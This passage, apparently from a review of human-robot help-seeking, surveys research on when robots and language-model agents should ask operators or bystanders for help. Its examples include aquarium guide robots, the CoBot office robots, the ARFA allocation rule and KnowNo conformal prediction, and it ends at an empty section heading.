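Yamashita and Higashinaka (2022), in *Data Collection for Empirically Determining the Necessary Information for Smooth Handover*, studied what an incoming operator needs to know by having two people take turns talking to the same user and leave notes for each other. Their Japanese-language account covers 60 conversations with 240 switches, including casual chat, advice and customer service. In it, they recommend presenting the conversation as question-and-answer pairs or as labelled facts, such as "favourite animal: white tiger". The table of answers on the Nifrel operator's screen was close to this format.

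Language models can now write such notes. Mochizuki, Yamashita and colleagues (2024), in *Construction and Evaluation of Sales and Educational Dialogue Systems in Parallel Conversations*, had GPT-4 summarise typed conversations about buying a smartphone or learning about a topic. Summaries cut to 20% of the original length conveyed about half of the content, and those cut to 40% conveyed about 70%. Prose summaries reduced the reader's mental workload, but a shortened dialogue built from the questions and answers reduced it most. Its workload score on NASA-TLX was 40% to 50% of the score for reading the whole conversation.

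A shorter summary should help most when the operator is busiest. Yamashita, Mochizuki and colleagues (2026) point out in *複数人同時対話における引継ぎのための抽象型の対話形式の対話要約の実証* that operators in earlier studies had enough time to follow each conversation, which may have hidden this benefit. In a large trial with light and heavy workloads, they found that summaries in dialogue form suited handoffs when the workload was heavy.

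A written summary does not replace the robots' spoken exchange, because it does nothing for the visitor while the operator reads. But the exchange can keep the operator waiting. At Nifrel, she was occupied for 36 seconds per conversation beyond the time she spent making her recommendation, and she must have spent much of that waiting for the robots to finish talking. An operator could use both by reading the summary during the exchange.

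Mochizuki and colleagues also compared conversations written entirely by the operator with conversations in which GPT-4 wrote half the messages. Users rated the shared conversations higher on four of five measures for sales and eight of ten for teaching. The tests were small, with 20 and 17 users, and the conversations were typed, which avoids the problems of noise and changing voices.

A later trial at Nifrel used a language model in a robot that moved among the public. *A Comparative Study of Human-operated and AI-driven Guidance* (2025), by Guo, Mochizuki and colleagues, describes 277 short tours of two pufferfish tanks. An operator spoke through the robot in 212 of them. In the other 65, GPT-4o wrote the replies while the operator drove the robot and controlled its gestures. If a reply was false, the operator could pause the model and correct the mistake.

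Visitors gave the human-operated tours an average of 6.0 out of 7 and the model's tours 5.4. The human tours scored significantly higher on nine of eleven questions, but not on how actively visitors took part or how much their interest in the fish grew. Operators expressed empathy more often, for instance by telling visitors they were lucky to see a fish puff itself up. The model's turns lasted nearly twice as long on average as the operators', and it prompted visitors with questions about twice as often.

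The researchers ran the model's tours only when the aquarium was fairly quiet, because the speech recogniser needed it. This probably helped the model, so the gap might have been wider at the usual noise level. But GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might close some of the gap.

The model did not reduce staffing, because every tour needed an operator throughout. Guo and colleagues do not report how often operators had to correct the model. An aquarium would need that figure to decide whether one person could oversee several such robots.

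## Robots that can also call people nearby

A remote operator can recommend a souvenir through a robot with no arms, but she cannot use it to open a door or clear a cable from the floor. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) point out in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* that putting a person in control of such a robot doesn't change what its body can do. For such tasks, the robot needs a local helper, someone beside it such as a member of staff or a passer-by.

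In *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction*, Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010) describe CoBot, a wheeled office robot at Carnegie Mellon University whose first job was to guide visitors from one meeting to the next. They call the relationship symbiotic because each side does what the other can't. The robot plans a route through a building the visitor doesn't know, and the visitor can open doors and lift a cup of coffee for the robot, which has no arms.

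### Asking the visitor for directions

CoBot asked for help when its chance of completing an action was below a threshold. For doors and coffee the chance was zero, so it always asked. Driving was harder to judge, because CoBot estimated its position from wifi signals and sometimes got lost. It kept many guesses about its position and asked for help if they were spread over more than two metres or implied different next actions, such as turning and driving straight on. The visitor then tapped the robot's location on a map and CoBot carried on, which makes this an advice request.

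The researchers compared four rules for when to ask, on an 818-metre route with twelve meetings:

| CoBot asks when | Questions | Waiting for answers | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 s | 1,666 s |
| The guesses are spread out | 25 | 200 s | 1,523 s |
| The guesses disagree about the next move | 38 | 304 s | 1,495 s |
| Either sign appears | 62 | 496 s | 1,511 s |
| Both signs appear | 8 | 64 s | 1,547 s |

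Every rule reduced driving time, because CoBot overshot fewer rooms and junctions. But only the strictest rule is known to have saved time overall. Including stops for replanning, CoBot finished in 1,653 seconds under that rule, compared with 1,692 without asking and 2,015 when either sign was enough to prompt a question. CoBot did better when it asked only if the answer might change its next move. Under the strictest rule, it never asked in a corridor, where it would keep going whatever its exact position.

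The saving was just 39 seconds, and it would have disappeared if the wait for each answer had been 13 seconds instead of eight. The waiting times come to exactly eight seconds per question under every rule, which suggests that the researchers used a fixed figure.

Five people who had never been in the building then tried CoBot on a schedule of four meetings. Four of them thought it asked too many questions. Still, four of the five said they would use it again, and the other said he would if it asked fewer questions.

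### Planned stops at the lift

A visitor walking beside the robot is always there to help, but CoBot lost this advantage when it began running errands alone. *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2012) describes a later version, CoBot-2, which carried objects and messages between floors but could not press a lift button.

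The station robot had to detect trouble during a conversation, but CoBot-2 knew before setting off that it would need help with the lift. Its route planner marked each part of the journey that the robot could not manage alone and added a stop for help. A lift journey had three stops:

- Outside the lift, CoBot-2 asked someone to press the call button, say which of the two lifts was coming and hold the door.
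- Once inside, it asked for its floor and for someone to announce when they arrived.
- At that floor, it waited for the person's answer before driving out.

If someone announced the wrong floor, CoBot-2 could detect the mistake from the marker on the ceiling outside the lifts, which identified the floor. It then planned a new route and asked for help again. The researchers also taught it to read the floor number inside the lift with its camera, and to ask a person only if that failed.

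CoBot-2 relied on the people who had booked a task to load and unload it, and they had a reason to help because they wanted the job done. At the lift, it relied on people who were about to press the buttons anyway.

Veloso and colleagues ran the robot on four floors for two hours every weekday over two weeks. More than a hundred people registered to use it, and it completed 140 tasks and travelled 8.7 km. The time divides up as follows:

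| | Time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 6 h 17 min | 68% |
| Waiting for someone to move out of the way | 36 min | 7% |
| Waiting for help with the lift | 1 h 2 min | 11% |
| Waiting for the people who booked the tasks | 1 h 18 min | 14% |

CoBot-2 spent a quarter of its working time waiting for help, an average of one minute per task. This wait matters little when the robot is carrying post.

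If nobody helped CoBot-2 at the lift within five minutes, it emailed the research group. Veloso and colleagues say this was not usually necessary but do not report how many emails the robot sent. If nobody pressed the "Done" button at the end of a task, CoBot-2 recorded the task as complete and left for the next one, possibly with the parcel still on board. The 140 tasks recorded as complete may therefore include some failed deliveries.

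### Whom to ask when the lift lobby is empty

Of the 140 tasks, 66 involved more than one floor. Rosenthal and Veloso report that the robot waited an average of one minute for help with 66 such tasks, apparently the same ones. The short wait surprised them, because they had found that people came to the lift only once every five or ten minutes, depending on the floor. But the robot was new, and curious people had been following it around.

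CoBot's researchers did not expect this to last, so they planned for an empty lobby. The robot could drive to an office and ask someone to walk back to the lift with it, but that would interrupt the person's work. The researchers surveyed 50 people about whom the robot should ask. When there might be someone at the lift, participants said 60% of the time that CoBot should look there first. Most were willing to walk up to 15 metres to help, and 17% would come from anywhere in the building. People were less likely to help if they were in a meeting or had been asked often or recently. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, also warn that people may get annoyed if a robot asks too often or at the wrong time.

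Survey participants also considered a case in which they left their desk, walked to the lift and found another person already there who could have pressed the button. Only 47% said they would then be willing to help again within eight hours, compared with 69% if the lobby had been empty. These answers come from a web survey about an imaginary robot, so real office workers may be more or less patient.

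Rosenthal and Veloso used the answers to calculate a penalty for each office. The penalty covered the robot's trip, the interruption, the helper's walk to the lift and the chance of finding somebody else there. It also covered the chance that the person was out, would refuse or didn't know how to help. Sensors showed which offices were occupied, and CoBot chose the office with the lowest penalty. Planning for every sequence of refusals would have taken too much computation, so the robot assigned a fixed high penalty to failure.

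CoBot also had to decide how long to wait before leaving the lift. If people arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of someone coming in the next minute never falls, so a robot that starts waiting never has a reason to stop. The researchers borrowed a rule from the "ski rental" problem. A skier who doesn't know how long she will keep up the sport should rent until she has spent the price of a pair of skis, then buy. She then pays at most twice what she would have paid if she had known how long she would ski. CoBot similarly waited about as long as it would take to fetch someone, then went to an office.

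A rough calculation shows what this gains. Suppose that fetching someone takes three minutes and the first person agrees:

| | Lift used every 5 min: mean time to get help | Office interrupted | Lift used every 10 min: mean time to get help | Office interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the lift | 5.0 min | Never | 10.0 min | Never |
| Go straight to an office | 3.0 min | Always | 3.0 min | Always |
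| Wait 3 min, then go | 3.9 min | 55% | 4.8 min | 74% |

Rosenthal and Veloso's more detailed simulation gave similar results. When the robot waited first instead of going straight to an office, it visited half as many offices on the busier floor and 20% fewer on the quieter one.

By the time the researchers tried the method on the real robot, the novelty had worn off. CoBot waited an average of 190 seconds at the lift before it went looking for someone, more than three times the earlier average wait for help. The trip to an office then added to the delay. The researchers call the test preliminary and don't report how many people refused. Still, the one-minute wait from the first fortnight is a poor guide to how quickly people will help a robot they see every day.

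### Trained staff in a hat shop

A shop can avoid this uncertainty by giving somebody the job of looking after the robot. *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (Porfirio, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) describes such an arrangement in a Japanese hat shop, where a human-like robot invited pedestrians in and encouraged customers to try on hats. "Robot wrangler" is a loose term for a person who keeps a robot working, whether by charging, guarding or fixing it. The description comes from the memory of two authors who had worked on the robot, not from a measured trial, and it gives no figures for calls, response times or sales.

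Two people looked after the robot during the field trial. One was a safety worker in the shop, usually with no background in robotics, who stopped the robot if a child ran towards it. The team trained this person to deal with simple, typical problems and wrote a manual of common hardware and navigation errors. For example, the robot sometimes got into narrow spaces, and someone had to steer it out with a controller.

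When the manual didn't cover a problem, a remote expert connected to the robot. The cause might be a loose sensor cable, a software bug or a customer doing something unexpected. Even the expert often could not find the cause quickly, so she gave the local worker a temporary fix and then searched the robot's logs. Afterwards, she updated the software or discussed a design change with the team.

In the account, the first step in finding help is the safety worker's manual, not a signal from the robot. Automatic detection matters less when somebody is beside the robot, since that person can see that it is stuck between two shelves. But the shop needed two people for one robot, and at least one of them had to be there the whole time. This made sense for a field trial, but it would be hard to justify as a way to save money on shop assistants.

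Having staff nearby is not enough. Porfirio and colleagues also describe a robot at a university help desk with a rare software fault that froze its conversation while its arms kept moving. One day this happened while the person in charge was at a meeting and nobody was covering for him. He came back to find the robot's joints overheating, even though it stood beside a staffed front desk. A robot that cannot detect its own fault needs somebody who can recognize the fault and knows what to do about it.

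### ARFA: choosing between a local and a remote person

If both a local and a remote person are available, the robot has to choose which one to interrupt. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* proposes a scoring rule for this choice, called ARFA. Each failure has three requirement scores from 0 to 1, for physical ability, cognitive ability and urgency. When an object is too big for the gripper, for example, the physical requirement is 0.9 to 1.0 and the cognitive requirement is 0.3 to 0.4. When an object is hidden behind another, the cognitive requirement is 0.8 to 1.0, because the operator has to work out what is wrong.

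ARFA keeps a lower and an upper estimate of each person's physical ability, cognitive ability and responsiveness. A person scores 1 on an ability if the requirement is below the lower estimate and 0 if it is above the upper one. In between, the score falls in a straight line. The failure goes to the person with the highest value of

score = A × (R − W)

A is the average of the three ability scores. W is the person's share of all the time that people have spent on failures so far. R rewards a good record, especially on urgent failures:

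R = u × (1 + h) / (1 + u), where h = 1 − (average recovery time / time limit)

and u is the urgency.

For example, an oversized box might have a physical requirement of 0.95, a cognitive requirement of 0.35 and an urgency of 0.8. The time limit is 100 seconds. The local person takes 30 seconds on average, so h is 0.7, and the remote person takes 65 seconds, so h is 0.35. These averages are the midpoints of the ranges in the paper's simulation, and the other personal details are invented. Each person has done half the work so far, so W is 0.5 for both.

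The local person meets all three requirements, so her A is 1. Her R is 0.8 × 1.7 / 1.8, or 0.76, and her score is 1 × (0.76 − 0.5) = 0.26. The remote person rates 0 for physical ability, 1 for cognitive ability and, say, 0.5 for responsiveness, which gives an A of 0.5. With an R of 0.60, the remote person's final score is 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.5) = 0.05. The box goes to the local person, which is the right choice.

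The result can change even though the box stays the same:

| | Local score | Remote score | Box goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency 0.8, work shared equally | 0.26 | 0.05 | Local person |
| Urgency 0.8, local person has done 70% of the work | 0.06 | 0.15 | Remote person |
| Urgency 0.2, work shared equally | −0.22 | −0.18 | Remote person |

Because the local person is busy, ARFA assigns the box in the second row to someone who cannot touch it. The paper accepts that balancing the workload may give people tasks beyond their abilities, but argues that this only slows the recovery. That is true of a hard puzzle, but not of a box that someone must handle physically. The problem in the third row is that R is smaller than W at low urgency, so both scores are negative. Multiplying a negative score by a low ability brings it closer to zero, which gives the less capable person an advantage. A simple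 remedy would be to rule out anyone who cannot do the job before comparing scores.

ARFA learns the abilities from results. The estimates start at 0 and 1. After each failure, the software adjusts them based on whether the person finished within a time limit, which is shorter for urgent failures. In one simulated run, the estimates settled after about 20 failures.

Twenty people tested the method in pairs, with one person beside a nursing robot and the other at a screen. The robot collected medicines from shelves while both participants solved small Sudoku puzzles, and the researchers simulated failures that interrupted them. They compared ARFA with random allocation:

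| | Random | ARFA |
|---|---|---|
| Time with an unresolved failure | 313 s | 258 s |
| Time to finish the whole task | 633 s | 572 s |
| Failures resolved in time, both people | 69% | 85% |
| Failures resolved in time, remote person | 40.5% | 55% |
| Failures resolved in time, local person | 99.2% | 100% |
| Difference in recovery time between the two people | 132 s | 34 s |
| Sudoku puzzles solved per minute | 1.38 | 1.37 |

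The improvement is real, but it is over random allocation, which is easy to beat. The paper also doesn't explain what happened when random allocation assigned the remote person an object that only the local person could move. If these cases counted as failures, they made random allocation look worse.

ARFA must have sent about two thirds of the failures to the local person, since her success rate was 100%, the remote person's was 55%, and the combined rate was 85%. Sending her a random two thirds would alone have raised the combined rate from 69% to about 80%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from using the local person more, rather than from matching failures to skills. A fairer test would compare ARFA with a simple rule that sends physical problems to the local person and everything else to the remote one.

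ARFA also needs the type of failure as an input. The researchers created each failure themselves, so they knew its type. A robot in a public place would have to identify the type itself.

### What local help costs

In the ARFA study, the local participant was faster than the remote one but was interrupted about twice as often. The workload looked balanced because the researchers measured it in seconds. The interruptions did not lower the local participant's Sudoku score, but a puzzle is easy to put down. A nurse might not consider the work evenly shared if she had to leave a patient twice as often as a remote colleague had to leave a screen.

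Local staff can also end up doing this work without being assigned it. Porfirio and colleagues describe museum security guards who ended up protecting a robot from visitors. Such work is easy to leave out when calculating what a robot saves, because it is in nobody's job description. Commercial fleets, by contrast, pay their remote staff to answer robots.

Bystanders have no obligation to help a robot. The people who pressed buttons for CoBot in its building could also book it, so they might get something in return, but a pedestrian who frees a robot delivering someone else's food doesn't get that benefit. *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (2024) describes sessions in which 17 participants acted out how a street robot might get help from passers-by. Making a request playful can make people more willing to help, but Porfirio and colleagues warn that it can also exploit them. A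 company whose robots regularly need help from strangers is getting unpaid labour, even if people are happy to help.

How quickly a robot gets help depends on who provides it. In the ARFA simulation, which drew on an earlier user study, a local person took 10 to 50 seconds to resolve a failure and a remote person took 40 to 90 seconds, but both were already waiting for the robot's call. A robot that relies on bystanders must first wait for someone to appear. CoBot waited one minute when it was new and longer once people were used to it.

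The rule for deciding when to call an operator can also decide whom to call, if the robot estimates the expected loss for each person. A remote operator is often the better choice for a question that anyone could answer from a picture, because the call interrupts nobody at the site. But a remote operator can't press a lift button. CoBot-2 ran for two hours on weekdays, when people were around. At night, it might have been unable to go upstairs even with a remote operator on duty.

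## A kitchen robot that asks when its instructions are ambiguous

CoBot asked for directions when its guesses about its position were spread over more than two metres. A fixed limit like this is easy to program, but it gives no way to tell how often the robot will go wrong without asking. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that lets the user choose how often the robot may be wrong, then works out from past cases when it has to ask. The researchers, from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, called the method KnowNo, for "know when you don't know". They believed they were the first to use its underlying statistical technique, conformal prediction, for robots that plan with a language model.

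In one example, somebody tells a robot in an office kitchen to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The instruction could mean either bowl, and the wrong choice could start a fire.

### From an instruction to a short list

A large language model does the planning. It receives the instruction and a list of the objects on the counter as text, and writes four different actions the robot could take next. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", labels the options A to E, and has the model pick one letter. The probability the model assigns to each letter is that option's score.

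The robot uses letters because the probability a language model assigns to a whole sentence depends heavily on the sentence's length. When Ren and colleagues used whole-sentence probabilities in a simulated task with vague quantities such as "a few blocks", the robot asked for help every time, compared with 79% of the time when it used letters.

The robot discards every action that scores below a cut-off. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it makes an advice request, asking the person to choose, for example, between the plastic bowl and the metal one.

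Usually only the person who gave an ambiguous instruction knows what it meant. A remote operator can tell that a metal bowl doesn't belong in a microwave, but not which of two drawers somebody had in mind. A robot in a public place would therefore often do better to ask the visitor who gave the instruction than to call an operator.

### Calculating the cut-off

A language model's scores are not reliable probabilities, so a cut-off such as 0.3 means little by itself. Conformal prediction makes the cut-off meaningful by checking the model's scores on cases whose right answers are known. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the technique needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data.

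The developers first collect N calibration cases and label the right action in each. Let f(x, y) be the model's score for action y in situation x. For each calibration case, they calculate

s = 1 − f(x, right action)

which is high when the model rated the right action poorly. They sort these values from lowest to highest. If ε is the acceptable error rate, they take the value in position

k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

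and call it q. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action for which

f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q

Suppose there are nine calibration cases (with invented scores) and the user accepts an error rate of 20%.

| Position | Score of the right action | s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
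| 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Here k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is 0.70 and the cut-off is 0.30. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.41, both are above the cut-off, so the robot asks. If somebody wants a Coke and picking up the Coke scores 0.93, the robot picks it up.

With an acceptable error rate of 10%, k would be 9 and the cut-off would fall to 0.10, so the robot would ask more often. At 5%, k would be 10, but there are only nine cases, so the robot would have to keep every action and ask every time until its developers collected more.

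If the new case comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its value of s is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, and whenever it is, the right action passes the cut-off. This holds even if the model is poor. A poor model gives right actions low scores, which lowers the cut-off and makes the robot ask more questions.

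### What the guarantee covers

The robot's short list is guaranteed to contain the right action with a probability of at least 1 − ε. This probability is an average over all the calibration sets that the developers might have collected, and a set of nine cases can easily be unrepresentative. With a target of 80%, about one such set in ten would give a true rate below 63%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and chose a stricter cut-off, to be 99% sure of reaching the target with the cases they had. By their formula, being 99% sure of reaching 85% means aiming for about 89%. Labelling 400 cases took them an hour and a half for single actions and four hours for tasks with several steps.

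Errors add up in tasks with several steps. If each of three actions were right 85% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be right only 61% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrated on whole sequences, using the lowest score that any right action received in each sequence, so that the guarantee applies to the complete plan.

The method assumes that the person will choose the right action from the short list. If they choose wrongly, the plan will be wrong even though the list contained the right action. The method also assumes that the text given to the language model is accurate, so it would have treated a destination misheard at the railway station as a clear instruction.

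The guarantee also does not apply to each kind of request separately. If three quarters of requests are easy and the robot gets 95% of them right, it can get just 55% of the rest right and still average 85%. In a station, most of those harder requests might come from children. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that, in general, no method can guarantee the same rate for every individual situation without further assumptions.

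In at least one such case, the kitchen robot succeeded by luck. A person told it to put the soda in the drawer without saying which of two drawers. Only the top drawer passed the cut-off, so the robot didn't ask. The person did mean the top drawer, and the case counted as a success, but Ren and colleagues attribute the result to the model's bias towards top drawers. If the person had meant the other drawer, not asking would have been a missed request.

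### How often it asked, and how often it succeeded

Ren and colleagues' tests of KnowNo included two physical robots. In 50 trials, a robot arm sorted toy food onto two plates according to a person's tastes, given only some of those tastes. The mobile kitchen robot fetched things, put them away or threw them out. The researchers compared KnowNo with a robot that never asked and with a simpler rule, which adds actions to the list in order of score until the scores add up to a chosen total. They set that total so that the rule and KnowNo would plan equally well in simulation.

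| | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asks | | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials, 58% of steps |
| Sorting, simpler rule | | 76% | 72% | 100% of trials, 72% of steps |
| Sorting, never asks | | 41% | 38% | 0% |

The plans met their targets, but the kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks. Failed movements explain nearly all of the difference. The plans were right 87% of the time and the robot carried out a chosen action successfully about 86% of the time, which multiply to 75%. A user who asked for 85% would get that rate for correct plans, but not for finished tasks.

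The robots also asked often, with 67 questions in 100 kitchen tasks. This led to about 25 more correct plans than never asking. For most of the other 42 questions, the model's first choice must already have been right, though sometimes only by luck. The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous instructions, so a robot with clearer orders would ask less. In their simulations, the robot asked in 18% of cases when people used unusual names for objects, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, and in 69% when they didn't say on which side of an object to put something.

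With GPT-3.5, a weaker language model, in place of Google's PaLM 2, the kitchen planner still met its planning target but asked for help more often. It was right 87% of the time and asked in 86% of cases. *CoFineLLM* (2025) aims to reduce these requests by training the language model so that fewer actions pass the cut-off, and its robot planner asked less often than the methods it was compared with.

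The robot used the same cut-off whether a mistake would waste a minute, like fetching the wrong snack, or might start a fire, like microwaving a metal bowl. The rule given earlier, which weighs the expected losses from acting and asking, would require more certainty before using the microwave. Developers could get a similar effect by calibrating dangerous tasks separately with a lower ε, but they would then need enough calibration cases for each group.

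### When the new cases are different

In these experiments, the researchers drew the test cases at random from the same lists of objects and instructions as the calibration cases. This is a fair test of the mathematics, but it ensures that the test cases resemble the calibration cases, which is the condition least likely to hold in a public place. A station robot calibrated on weekday commuters will meet families during a festival. When a line breaks down, hundreds of people will ask it about replacement buses that appear in none of its calibration cases.

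Ren and colleagues imagined a robot collecting its calibration cases at home from its own user, who would tell it what she had meant. A station robot would have to collect its cases from strangers, and the people who stop to explain what they meant are probably in less of a hurry than the people it will later serve.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) sets a limit on the damage. In the form given by *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), the short list contains the right action with a probability of at least

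1 − ε − (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_N d_N)

Each d measures how much the probabilities of the data would change if a calibration case swapped places with the new one, from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). Each w is how much weight a calibration case gets in setting the cut-off. In the ordinary method, every weight is 1/(N + 1).

Suppose that 400 commuter cases each have a d of 0.3 compared with a festival visitor. The guaranteed rate falls from 85% to 55%, although the robot may do better because this is only a lower limit. If 50 of the cases came instead from an earlier, similar festival, the developers could restore the 85% guarantee by setting the weights of the other 350 to zero, but the result would depend more on chance because 50 cases is a small sample. They would also have to know that a festival was on, and they would have no cases to use for the first breakdown of its kind.

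The loss can be just as large in practice. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) tested conformal prediction on recorded movements of a physical robot, with a target of 90%. As the researchers made the new movements less like the calibration data, the true rate fell from 90.2% to 81.6%, 69.0% and then 55.0%. Reweighting the calibration data restored the rate to about 91% in every case. But the change was controlled, and the new data still overlapped with the calibration data. There is no such overlap for a replacement bus that is absent from the robot's data.

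### Asking about abilities as well as intentions

KnowNo assumes that the robot can do whatever it plans. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, dropped this assumption. Their robot arm generates ten possible movements and uses a learned simulation to predict where each would lead. A vision-language model describes the results in words and scores them against the instruction, along with the option "none of the above". Conformal prediction then produces a short list as before:

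- If one movement remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks what the person wants.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over and show it how.

The robot can ask a person for advice or hand over control, and it uses the same calculation to choose between the two. This way, people don't have to take control when a short answer would do.

Yuan and colleagues also reduced biases like the one towards top drawers by having the model list what the person might have meant before it scores the movements. For example, "the hole on my dominant-hand side" depends on whether the speaker is left-handed. If all ten movements put the block in the right-hand hole, a model asked directly tends to accept them, but one that has first considered a left-handed user is more likely to say that none may be suitable. Simply telling the model to reason step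 by step worked badly, and in some tests made it ask nearly every time.

With a target of 85%, this method usually kept the right options on the list without asking too many questions. Asking for clarification raised success with ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over a version without calibration, a gain of three successes in 20 trials. The table shows the share of each task's steps in which a person intervened.

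| | Moving a cup | Inserting a block |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues' method | 6% | 5% |
| A person watches and decides when to step in | 10% | 6% |
| Robot asks when several trained controllers disagree | 16% | 26% |

The first row makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers counted a whole question and answer as one step. The percentages also don't reflect that the person in the second row had to watch all the time.

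Vision-language-action models turn camera pictures and an instruction into movements without first writing a plan. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) trained an addition to such a model that predicts how far the model's next movement will be from an expert's. The robot asks for help when the predicted distance exceeds a threshold. Liu and colleagues calibrate this method directly on whether the task succeeds.

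To choose the threshold, the developers run the robot on a set of calibration tasks with each candidate and count the failures. A candidate passes only if a robot with the highest acceptable failure rate would be very unlikely to fail so few times. Suppose this rate is 20%, there are 200 tasks and ten candidates, and the developers want at most a 5% chance of approving a bad candidate. Dividing the 5% among the ten candidates means testing each at the 0.5% level. To pass, a candidate can then have at most 25 failures, well below the 40 expected at a 20% failure rate. The robot uses the passing threshold that led to the fewest requests.

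In simulation, the robot reached its target in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task type, and missed the other by about one percentage point. It asked for help at 14% to 66% of its decision points. With one of the three models, average success rose from 62.8% without help to 72.0% with it. Asking just as often but at random raised success only to 65.5%, so most of the gain came from the timing of the requests.

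However, some of the targets were low. On the longest tasks, the target was a success rate of only 40%, and that model reached 42.7% while passing two thirds of its decisions to an expert. The expert was another trained program, which answered immediately and without fatigue, and few services could afford to employ a person to answer that often.

The robot also stored the expert's corrections and needed less help over time. Because the corrections changed its behaviour, Liu and colleagues had to recalibrate after each update. Recalibration is manageable in simulation, where a computer can reset the same task and try every threshold on it, but researchers can't replay a robot's encounter with a traveller in a station.

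Neither method estimates whether the person's help will be useful, whereas the search robot built by Jiang and colleagues learns from the outcomes of earlier interventions. Perception is another gap in both methods. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) addresses it for robots that have to find an object in a picture. In tests with simulated answers, its conformal methods identified objects more accurately than KnowNo for any given number of questions.

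### Noticing a failure under way

A robot may choose the right action but fail to carry it out, for example by dropping the bowl. Several recent systems therefore watch the robot as it moves and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. These systems often use conformal prediction too, but with a different guarantee. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a detector calibrated only on successful runs. It sets the alarm threshold so that at most a chosen share of normal runs will trigger a false alarm.

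This guarantee limits false requests but not missed ones, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. KnowNo's guarantee has the opposite weakness, since a robot that asked every time would satisfy it. Buyers of a robot with "guaranteed" help requests should ask which error the guarantee limits and request measurements of the other.

The timing of the alarm also matters. For *FailureSpot* (2026), researchers went through recordings frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly went wrong, such as by missing an object or getting stuck. They could then compare the time of the alarm with when the failure began, which is more informative than counting every alarm before the end of the run. The alarm threshold changes during the task because a warning score that is normal while the robot is gripping something may be unusual while it is moving through empty space.

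*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two detectors and raises an alarm if either is triggered. One reliably catches many failures, including dangerous behaviour, and the other can respond before the robot starts to move erratically. The researchers tested the combination on six physical tasks, with about 80 runs. Combining detectors this way catches more failures but can also cause more false alarms. If each detector is set to interrupt 5% of normal runs, the pair may interrupt up to 10%.

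Developers have become fairly open about the limits of these guarantees outside the laboratory. The two-armed robot's developers write that the guarantee doesn't strictly hold in use because surroundings change, parts wear and sensors drift. *SentryVLA* (2026) treats its calibrated score as a practical warning signal on physical robots and claims no formal guarantee there. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to prepare for change by training and calibrating a detector on deliberately altered situations, but this can help only with the kinds of change included.

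Another approach is to keep adjusting the threshold while the robot works, as *CoCoNav* (2026) does for a robot that moves through crowds. The robot predicts where pedestrians will walk, compares the predictions with where they actually go, and allows a wider margin when its errors grow. Under certain conditions, this limits the long-run error rate, though the robot may still make a burst of errors when the crowd first changes.

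This is hard for a guide robot. A robot that predicts somebody's path can check its prediction within seconds, but a guide robot usually gets no feedback on directions it gives without asking, because a traveller it has misunderstood walks away. It gets answers mainly when it asks, and those can't show how often it is wrong when its confidence is high. Whoever runs the service would have to check a random sample of the conversations in which the robot did not call an operator, and use the results to adjust the cut-off.

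## A search robot that learned when help pays

KnowNo assumes that the person will choose the right action when the robot asks. Jiang and colleagues dropped this assumption in their 2026 study of a robot that explores unknown places. The robot is meant to call only when it is unlikely to make progress alone and the operator is likely to help. It should keep trying by itself in the kinds of places where operators tend to make things worse.

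Most of the researchers work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the robot uses navigation software from CSIRO's entry in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which robots searched tunnels and caves for objects such as backpacks and dummies of survivors. The operator helps by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. This is closer to advice than to a handoff, because the robot drives there itself and then goes back to exploring, so nobody has to decide when to return control.

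Earlier methods focused on the robot's own difficulties. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, taught a program to detect states it could not escape alone, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off a table. Igbinedion and Karaman (2023), in *Learning When to Ask for Help*, used a navigating robot's uncertainty to decide when it should ask for help. Their robot succeeded in 91% of validation runs with an intervention rate of 30%, compared with 52% for the baseline. Neither method accounts for the quality of help varying from place to place.

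### How novices and experienced operators differ

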